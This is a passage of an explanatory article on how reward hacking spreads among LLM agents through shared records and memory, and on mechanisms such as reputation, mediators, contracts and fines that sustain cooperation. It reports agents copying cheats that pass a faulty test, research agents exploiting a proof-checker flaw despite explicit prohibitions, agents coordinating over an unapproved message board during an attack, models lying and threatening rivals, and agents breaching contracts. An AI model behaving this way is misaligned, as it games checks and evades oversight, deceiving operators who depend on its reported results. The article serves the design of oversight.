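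| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's high cheating rate without any example probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Teams therefore didn't need a planted cheater to start cheating.

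An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the only change was an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it, which shows that permission matters. The method also matters, because a cheat was the only code in the record that passed. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

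Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82% cheated if it showed the same cheat as accepted. A warning placed in the record instead, as a note above the honest agent's own code, had almost no effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours over five rounds. One planted agent cheated every time, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nothing in the record was labelled. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters at that same point was 12% instead of 30%.

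On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the results don't show that cheating always spreads through the networks. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test that honest agents could not pass, and cheating may be less attractive where honest work can succeed.

### Which models copy, and on which tasks

Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But that result is a poor basis for choosing a model family. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat, then gave the small models' code to other models as examples, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. When the examples came from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and 85% after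 ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. A low rate can also mean that a model couldn't work out how to use the cheat, although GPT-5.5 is a capable model.

Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans, so separating planners from programmers doesn't block it. In another test, Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents. Honest solutions gradually diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left, and with one model it increased.

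A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose each agent reads k accepted solutions, of which a small share x are cheats. About kx of the agents then see one cheat. If they copy it with probability θ, and agents that see no cheats solve the task honestly with probability u, then

new share of cheats ≈ x × kθ ÷ u

Cheating that starts out rare will spread if kθ is greater than u. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the share of cheats shrinks by almost half at each step if agents can solve 90% of tasks honestly, but grows by two-thirds if they can solve only 30%. An operator should therefore watch shared records most closely on difficult tasks, where few honest solutions compete with the cheats.

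### Alarms that nobody answered

Google DeepMind's case study of 100 research agents, published in September 2026, shows what can happen when agents do object. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. A program checked their proofs, and every accepted proof automatically went into a shared library. The agents also had a public bulletin board and direct messages. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

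The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw in the checker, and its fraudulent proofs entered the library, where others learned from them. In less than half an hour, agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems. The Next Web reports how the population divided:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then exploited it | 5% |
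| Raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

More agents objected than cheated, but the objections had no effect. Some agents warned their peers, some organised a boycott, and others asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Those complaints went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents couldn't remove a proof or reopen a problem themselves. Each problem closed permanently after the first accepted proof, so once someone cheated on a problem, honest agents could no longer work on it.

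The lack of enforcement also encouraged more agents to cheat. One agent that had seen its peers go unpunished concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The checker had already approved the fraudulent proofs, and they were in the library before anyone objected, which fits Vaid's finding about warnings.

### Imitation within a run and selection over generations

None of these LLM experiments involved selection. The models stayed the same, and nobody copied the successful agents or removed the others. Cheating spread because agents read about it and imitated it, while the robots' signals changed because the program copied some robots more than others.

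Imitation and selection call for different remedies. Imitation can spread a behaviour within minutes, even if the behaviour brings no benefit; agents copied cheats that had been rejected. But the effect may end with the run. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Selection is slower and requires that the behaviour make agents more likely to be copied, but clearing the record doesn't undo it.

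Imitation can also lead to selection. Hu and colleagues found that agents assigning tasks could come to favour cheating agents without cheating themselves. If the operator then copies the agents that completed the most tasks, the cheaters leave more copies. In the DeepMind case, the agent that discovered the flaw saved it to memory for future runs. An operator who copied agents together with their memories would have passed knowledge of the flaw to the copies.

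To tell which process is causing the cheating, the operator can restart the same agents with an empty record and empty memories. If cheating falls to the rate of an agent working alone, the agents were imitating each other, and cleaning the shared material may be enough. If cheating stays high, the cause is in their prompts or models, and the operator has to change which variants it copies.

### Open, limited or audited channels

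Open channels let agents check each other's work. The DeepMind agents that reported the fraud found it because they could read the library, and The Next Web notes that cutting off communication would have removed this check without preventing the first cheat. Open channels are less useful when agents compete and the operator copies individual winners, since robots under those conditions evolved to mislead each other or hide what they knew.

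Limiting channels reduces how many agents can learn from one cheat. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, compared with 34% where links were random, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real. Fewer examples also mean a lower k in the calculation above. However, limiting channels also keeps good solutions and warnings from spreading as far.

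Software should enforce limits on contact between agents so that they can't get around them, and operators should look for unapproved channels as well as reading the approved ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents cooperated against their operator's rules in a July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, coordinating through a message board that nobody had approved. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

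Too much distrust is also risky. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training responsible. Agents need to refuse a harmful suggestion from a peer without treating every peer as an enemy.

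For most teams, the best choice is probably a channel that every agent can read but that shows work only after an audit. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before that decision. Keeping rejected cheats out of the record may also help, since many agents copied them, but nobody has tested this yet. The audit will make mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that reviewing agents reduced cheating but sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Anderson suggests using a different model family for monitoring, because agents that share a model may fail in the same way at the same time.

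An audit also needs a way to stop the spread quickly. In the DeepMind case, someone who read complaints once a day would have been far too late. The rate of accepted proofs roughly doubled when the cheating began, which an operator could easily have mistaken for progress. Complaints would be a better trigger. If several agents report the same entry, the system could hide it and stop awarding credit for similar work until someone has checked it. Reports should lead only to a check, though, because a selfish agent could otherwise block its rivals by complaining about them.

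## Adding reputation, mediators and contracts

An audited channel gives agents better information about each other, but it doesn't change what they gain by defecting. A designer can change that by adding rules that let agents play repeatedly with the same partner, see other agents' records, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that make payments depend on actions. All of these rules leave agents free to defect, and none brings in payoffs from outside the game, as a subsidy would.

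The examples below use a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs than before, shown for the player choosing the row:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

### Repetition and reputation

Repetition can sustain cooperation because an agent can respond to a defection in a later round. The agents must recognise each other, see what their partner did and not know which round is the last, but nobody has to enforce anything. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat resists both unconditional defectors and agents that alternate between defection and cooperation when w, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2.

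Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice need records of how others have behaved. Each round, an agent gets a new partner, looks up how that partner has treated others, and chooses its move, which then goes into its own record. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from third parties. It depends on accurate records that future partners can see and that agents can't escape by changing their names.

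Reputations can deter defection even if some partners don't see them. Suppose agents cooperate with everyone except known defectors, and a share q of a defector's later partners know it has defected. An agent that always defects earns 3 in the first round and then averages 3 − 2q per round, while a cooperator earns 2 every round. At w = 0.8, the expected totals are 15 − 8q and 10, so always defecting earns no more than cooperating once q reaches 5/8.

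Gossip can supply some of this information. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which people acted on third-party reports, even noisy ones, and other work in which gossip sustained cooperation among LLM agents. It also describes Hilbe and colleagues' 2018 finding that well-known reputation rules can become unstable when information is private, noisy and incomplete. Agents then disagree about who deserves help, and one agent's justified punishment looks to another like an unprovoked defection. A single public record prevents much of this disagreement.

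### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, by a rule that it announces in advance. A good rule for two players is to cooperate if both delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating then becomes a third possible move:

| | The other delegates | The other cooperates alone | The other defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
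| Cooperate alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 1 more against another delegator. But if the mediator cooperates even when only one agent delegates, delegators lose this protection, and a defector earns 3 from each of them.

The mediator must know which agents have delegated to it, be able to act for them, and follow its announced rule, but it doesn't need any agent's history.

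### Contracts that move payoffs

A contract can make agents pay each other depending on what they do. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example in which a defector must pay its partner 1.5. (They subtract 3 from every payoff in the game, which changes nothing.) If both defect, the payments cancel. Once both agents have signed, the game becomes:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
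|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Defect | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would work, because defecting originally earned an agent exactly 1 more in either column. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payment would have to exceed 2.

Selfish agents have a reason to sign the contract, because they earn 2 each if both sign. If either refuses, they play the original game, both defect and earn 1 each. But someone must be able to establish who defected and collect the payment. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, the software adjusts the agents' rewards directly, so they can't break the contract, whereas parties to most commercial contracts can.

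### Six models under four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared all four mechanisms using the same models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and left out the games' names.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a public goods game for three players, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. (For reputation, where partners change every round, the models played in mixed populations instead.)

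With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed agents only what their partner had done and to whom. Another also showed the histories of those earlier partners and of their partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and then voted for every design it approved of. The design with the most votes went into the game, but a contract took effect only if everyone then signed it.

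The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not computed |
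| Reputation, without them | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not computed |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition did much worse in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one player also hurts the other.

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to models that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, died out. With a mechanism, selection favored cooperation. Under mediation, for instance, GPT-4o often failed to delegate and averaged 0.24, while both Gemini versions averaged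 more than 0.85. As models like GPT-4o became rare, nearly the whole population delegated. This explains how mediation started well behind contracts but ended level with them.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. If some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the game does, the players can get those higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Repetition, and reputation with full histories, also allow a subgame-perfect equilibrium with these payoffs if another round is likely enough.

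The proof relies on a threat to return to the old equilibrium. The mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. The contract is the one above, but the payment is larger than any possible gain from defecting instead of 1.5. In repeated play, agents cooperate until someone defects and then stop.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that agents will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that everyone else refuses.

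How common a cooperative strategy must be before selection favors it depends on the mechanism. Agents that offer a free two-party contract, and defect if their partner refuses, earn as much as the defectors around them. They earn more when they meet each other, so they can spread from very small numbers. At w = 0.8, tit-for-tat needs more than a quarter of the population before it does better than defectors.

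A fee can remove the contract's advantage. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), the agent that proposes a commitment pays for arranging it. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), two agents that both join split a fixed cost. If proposers had to pay even when their partner refused, a rare proposer would earn less than the defectors around it, so contracts could not spread.

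### Why reputation fell short

Reputation scored far below the other mechanisms even though the theorem covers it. This is partly because punishing a defector can damage the punisher's own record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains the simplest reputation rule, image scoring, which judges agents only by their own actions. Suppose agents cooperate only with partners whose last move was to cooperate. An agent that meets a known defector can defect and earn 1 instead of 0, but its next partner will then defect against it, leaving it with 0 instead of 2. It therefore does better to cooperate with the defector if 2w > 1, which is true at w = 0.8.

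Agents that leave it to others to punish defectors are second-order free riders. They benefit from the punishment but don't risk their own record by punishing anyone themselves. As they spread, defectors find more partners to exploit.

If agents do punish, the damage to records builds up. Suppose one unconditional defector joins 99 agents that follow this rule, and all 100 are paired at random each round. After about 70 rounds, half of the 99 will have a defection as their last move, even though none of them defected first.

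A better rule does not penalize agents for defecting against a partner with a bad record. An agent applying it must know the records of its partner's earlier partners, which depend on the records of their own partners, and so on. The theorem's proof for reputation uses such a rule and requires unlimited history. With a limited history, Tewolde and colleagues could prove only a weaker result, a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that agents would have no reason to carry out. The experiment's three-round histories therefore had less theoretical support than the main theorem suggests.

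The models also made poor use of the information they had. Adding partners' histories lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, agents with partners' histories scored 0.54 when they saw two rounds, 0.36 with three and 0.41 with four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that LLMs may not handle long histories well. The score did not fall steadily as rounds were added, though, and each setting had only three runs.

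A good record didn't seem to help an agent much either. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Models other than the Gemini versions also defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many agents started with a bad record.

A designer could have a program apply the rule and show each agent's standing as "good" or "bad", so that agents don't have to work it out themselves. An LLM may be the wrong judge, and a fixed rule would be safer, because *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds current models too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run.

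### Whether cooperation would survive new variants

The scores of 0.99 and 1.00 after selection are encouraging, but selection only changed the population shares of six models and produced no new variants. In a real population, rewriting prompts could produce agents that specialise in exploiting the mechanism.

Contracts have a weakness like the one that let defectors back into populations of tit-for-tat. Suppose everyone signs the contract in the example, but some agents would cooperate even without one. While everyone signs, these agents earn the same as the rest, so their share can drift upwards. An agent that refuses to sign and always defects earns 3 from them and 1 from the others, while signers earn 2 from each other, so it can invade once the unconditional cooperators exceed half of the population. The mediator in the table prevents this drift, because an agent that cooperates without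 delegating earns nothing among delegators.

*Words are not Wind* (2023) models public commitments backed by reputation, with a wider range of strategies. Cooperation nearly always evolved when its benefits exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. Cooperation fell somewhat when the benefits were very large compared with the cost of arranging the commitment, where defecting strategies could spread, including fakers that make a commitment and break it.

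An experiment that added hostile agents to a market gives a different ranking from CoopEval. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market with 18 selfish agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one good, needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds the researchers added 16 "trolls" that always defected. These are the honest agents' average earnings in five of the eight markets:

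| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners, with public scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |

Mediation again did well, but contracts did worse than no mechanism. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract before every contracted trade, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. They also breached 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty for a breach was a flat 6, the value of two units of goods, so an agent that withheld three units and traded them elsewhere could still profit. A designer should set the penalty in proportion to the size of the deal.

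Reputation scores helped when agents could also drop bad partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) combined the two, and cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85, according to Ng and Shen. Dropping a partner punishes it without adding a defection to the punisher's own record, which avoids the problem with image scoring.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple trolls with LLM agents and improved their instructions over six versions. The best version cut honest agents' earnings under mediation by 13.3%. Its trolls mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Agents had to trust each other enough to propose a trade before the mediator could guarantee it, and trade between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of the attack.

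Each condition had only one run, and the first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Chance may therefore explain differences as large as the best attack's effect. The market also never copied its most successful traders, so it doesn't show what would happen if selection kept producing new attackers.

### Who enforces the rules

Without enforcement, many LLM agents break contracts when they benefit from doing so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks, with partners that kept to the contract as long as the model did. Depending on the model and its role, agents breached the contract in 16–90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once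 it had all the goods. Agents breached no less often when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

Telling agents not to breach first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. It also reduced their earnings considerably, because much of their income came from breaches. An operator that copied the highest earners would select against these instructions.

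The form of the contract affects how well enforcement works. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured tiles, giving up a chip of the same colour for each tile. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% when software carried out the contract automatically, and 46% when another model interpreted the agents' conversation instead. Agents with conversational contracts often declined trades they still needed, because they thought the contract already covered them.

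The enforcer can cheat too. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt Emergence World with agents from three organisations, all running on Grok. An honest central host prevented every crime. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of their false accusations. The other agents kept filing complaints but never proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents. The same attempts produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs with a shared record that every organisation checked for itself.

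Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no way to attack it, so the result needs independent testing. The result applies mainly to agents from different firms, since a firm that runs all the agents can usually enforce the rules itself. A record also has no effect unless someone acts on it. When the software signed every action but enforced no rules, crime stayed at its original level.

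### Who sets the terms

An agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can keep almost all the gain from cooperation. In the example, each agent earns 1 without a contract and 2 with one. The proposer can demand a signing fee of just under 1, which leaves its partner with slightly more than the 1 it would earn by refusing and gives the proposer almost 3.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when one agent proposes a contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total payoff. This rules out the universal defection that Tewolde and colleagues' theorem allows, but in the proof the proposer receives the entire improvement. Under selection, agents that demand larger fees would spread as long as others kept accepting, and measuring only cooperation would not reveal the change.

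LLM agents already agree to unequal terms. On boards where one agent could reach the goal without help, Wyse and colleagues let the two agents negotiate payments in points. In 39% of cases, only one agent received any payment. Contracts about which tiles to pay for were more balanced, and raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% without significantly changing the stronger agent's.

Voting on proposals, as in CoopEval, lets every agent influence the design but doesn't guarantee a sound one. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium, and the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. For routine dealings, a designer can instead offer a short list of tested terms and exclude deals that harm outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, and a contract that punishes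 defectors would enforce a price-fixing agreement just as well.

### When some agents stay outside

One agent's refusal to cooperate can undo cooperation for a whole group, whereas between two agents it does little damage as long as the other then protects itself by defecting. In CoopEval's public goods game, each of three players earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If a mediator contributes for two delegators while the third player stays outside, the delegators earn 1 each and the outsider earns 2. The third player then earns more by staying outside than by joining, so the mediator must not contribute unless all three delegate. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reaches a similar rule for reputation in groups: "all good, help; one bad, halt".

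A rule that lets agents cooperate only if every member joins is fragile in large groups. If each agent independently joins 95% of the time, all members join in 86% of groups of three but in only about 4% of groups of 64. Even a software fault that keeps one agent from responding would stop the others from cooperating.

The designer can lower the number of participants required, but this changes which agents survive. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) finds that only agents outside the commitment survived when the threshold was below three, both groups survived at three, and only agents inside survived above three. At thresholds other than three, cooperation was about the same as without commitment, because many of the surviving members joined and then defected. A designer who sees membership rise should therefore check what members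 contribute before concluding that cooperation has increased.

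## Adding fines, subsidies and planted cooperators

Besides setting up reputation, mediators and contracts, an operator can change payoffs from outside the game by fining agents that defect or paying agents that cooperate. Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, or the operator can plant agents that follow a fixed rule regardless of their payoffs.

### How large a fine must be

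In the public goods game with k = 2, an agent in a randomly formed group gains 1 − 2/n on average by defecting. Suppose the operator detects a defection with probability d and then takes F from the agent. Defecting no longer pays if

d × F > 1 − k/n

With d = 0.8, the fine must exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.63 in a group of 4 and 0.97 ÷ 0.8 = 1.21 in a group of 64. A fine equal to the one unit that the defector kept would therefore be too small in the larger group.

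Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent, because a cooperator then risks a fine too. If the operator fines cooperators by mistake with probability e, the condition becomes

(d − e) × F > 1 − k/n

| Defectors fined | Cooperators fined | Fine must exceed, group of 4 | Fine must exceed, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.94 |
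| 50% | 10% | 1.25 | 2.42 |

If the operator fines cooperators as often as defectors, no fine works, however large. When most agents cooperate, even a modest error rate can produce more wrongful fines than correct ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 agents defect, the rates in the third row produce 16 correct fines and 98 wrongful ones.

These figures assume that agents compete for copies with the whole population. If the operator instead copies the best earner in each group, the gap to close is 1, since a defector always earns 1 more than the cooperators beside it. The fine must then exceed 1.25 at d = 0.8, whatever the group size. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, give the gap for any population of N agents:

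gap = 1 − k(N − n) ÷ (n(N − 1))

For 100 agents in groups of 4 it is 0.52, and it reaches 1 when the whole population forms a single group.

A heavier fine lets the operator check less often. In a group of 4, a fine above 5 would deter defection even if the operator caught only one case in ten. But a defector earns at most 2.5 a round in that game, so it might be unable to pay. Each wrongful fine would also do more damage.

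### Fines, subsidies and the cheapest mix

A subsidy to cooperators can close the same gap. Payoff-biased imitation depends only on the difference between payoffs, so paying every cooperator 0.6 has the same effect on copying as taking 0.6 from every defector. The cost to the operator differs, though. Duong and Han assume that imposing a unit of fine costs as much as paying a unit of subsidy, so with i cooperators among N agents, an incentive of size θ costs i × θ per round as a subsidy and (N − i) × θ as a fine.

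Duong and Han prove that subsidies cost less in total than fines if the incentive θ is smaller than the gap, and more if it is larger. This is because most agents still defect when the incentive is small, so the operator has few cooperators to pay, while a large incentive leaves few defectors to fine. Since the population cooperates more than half the time only if the incentive exceeds the gap, fines are cheaper for most designers.

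An operator who can switch between fines and subsidies can do better still. With 10 cooperators among 100 agents, subsidies cost 10θ and fines cost 90θ, so it makes sense to start with subsidies and switch to fines once half the population cooperates. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) lets fines and subsidies differ in effect per unit spent. If each unit spent on fines takes three units from a defector, but each unit spent on subsidies gives a cooperator only one, the operator should switch when a quarter of the population cooperates.

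Duong and Han also calculate the smallest incentive that keeps the population cooperating for a share ω of the time in the long run, if new variants are rare:

θ = gap + ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)) ÷ (β(N − 1))

For 100 agents in groups of 4, with selection strength β = 1, an incentive of 0.54 is needed for 90% cooperation and 0.56 for 99%. For 10 agents, the figures rise to 0.91 and 1.18 because chance has more influence in a small population and the incentive must outweigh it.

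The smallest sufficient incentive isn't always the cheapest overall. In one of the paper's examples, three agents play a two-player game under strong selection. A subsidy of 1.94 per cooperator achieves 70% cooperation at an expected total cost of 26.4. Raising the subsidy to 2.16 lowers the expected total to 25.6 and raises cooperation to 99%, because the population settles sooner. These totals cover only the periods when both cooperators and defectors are present. An operator who has to keep paying after everyone cooperates would spend far more, which is another reason to prefer fines.

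### Punishment by peers and by a standing fund

Agents can also fine each other through peer punishment, in which an agent gives up part of its own payoff to reduce a defector's. Some agents, called second-order free riders, may contribute but never punish, so they earn more than punishers whenever there is a defector to punish. When nobody defects, the free riders' share of the population can drift upwards until defectors can invade, as can happen with unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players.

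In pool punishment, agents pay into a fund before each game, and the fund fines defectors. Agents pay even when nobody defects, but the fund's accounts show who hasn't paid, so it can fine those agents too.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared peer and pool punishment in groups of five. Each contribution of 1 was tripled and divided among the other four players. A peer punisher paid 0.7 to fine a defector 0.7, and a pool punisher paid 0.7 in advance. Players could also stay out of the game and earn 1. At these values, a rare defector can invade a population of contributors if fewer than 36% of them are peer punishers.

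For a population of 100 that always copies higher earners and rarely tries anything new, their formulas give these long-run shares:

| Available system | Fines for defectors only | Fines for contributors who don't punish as well |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 14% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |
| Peer | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% pool punishers |

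A fund that fines everyone who doesn't support it is therefore the most stable arrangement, but Sigmund and colleagues write that "efficiency is traded for stability". When all players contribute, peer punishers earn 2 each and pool punishers only 1.3.

In their model, neither system evolves if players must take part in the game, because defectors then take over permanently. When players can stay out, they abandon a game full of defectors, contributors later find it worth restarting, and each restart gives punishers another chance to establish themselves. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* finds that punishment can evolve without help from another mechanism if punishers strike the right balance between targeting defectors and targeting non-punishers. An operator can avoid the problem by collecting payments to the fund automatically.

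Rewards can also start a punishment fund. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows that a reward fund can move a large population from free riding to pool punishment, especially if it also rewards those who contribute to the punishment fund. Pool punishment remains after the rewards eventually disappear.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model on people playing for money in groups of five. When both the fund and peer punishment were available, and contributors who didn't punish were fined, most players in a group paid for the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. In groups that had only the fund, extending the fines to non-punishers reduced defection but also cut earnings by about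 a third. Traulsen and colleagues note that these groups would have done better by switching from the fund to peer punishment, but no single player could gain by leaving the fund.

A designer should therefore judge a system of fines by what agents earn after paying for it, as *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) also recommends. In the k = 2 game, each agent earns 1 more per round under full cooperation than under full defection, so monitoring that costs more than 1 per agent per round leaves agents with less than they would earn under full defection without monitoring.

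### LLM agents that could sanction each other

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

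The agents could see everyone's recent choices but not who had made them, so they couldn't build up reputations or hold grudges. The prompts set no goal. Each agent would earn 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same design:

| Players | Share of tokens contributed | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
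|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
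| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models (the o1 and o3 series) contributed 27–63% of their tokens, compared with 69–94% for the conventional models. Agents running on o1-mini contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of their decisions, and often justified this by arguing that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff. None of the conventional models contributed so little.

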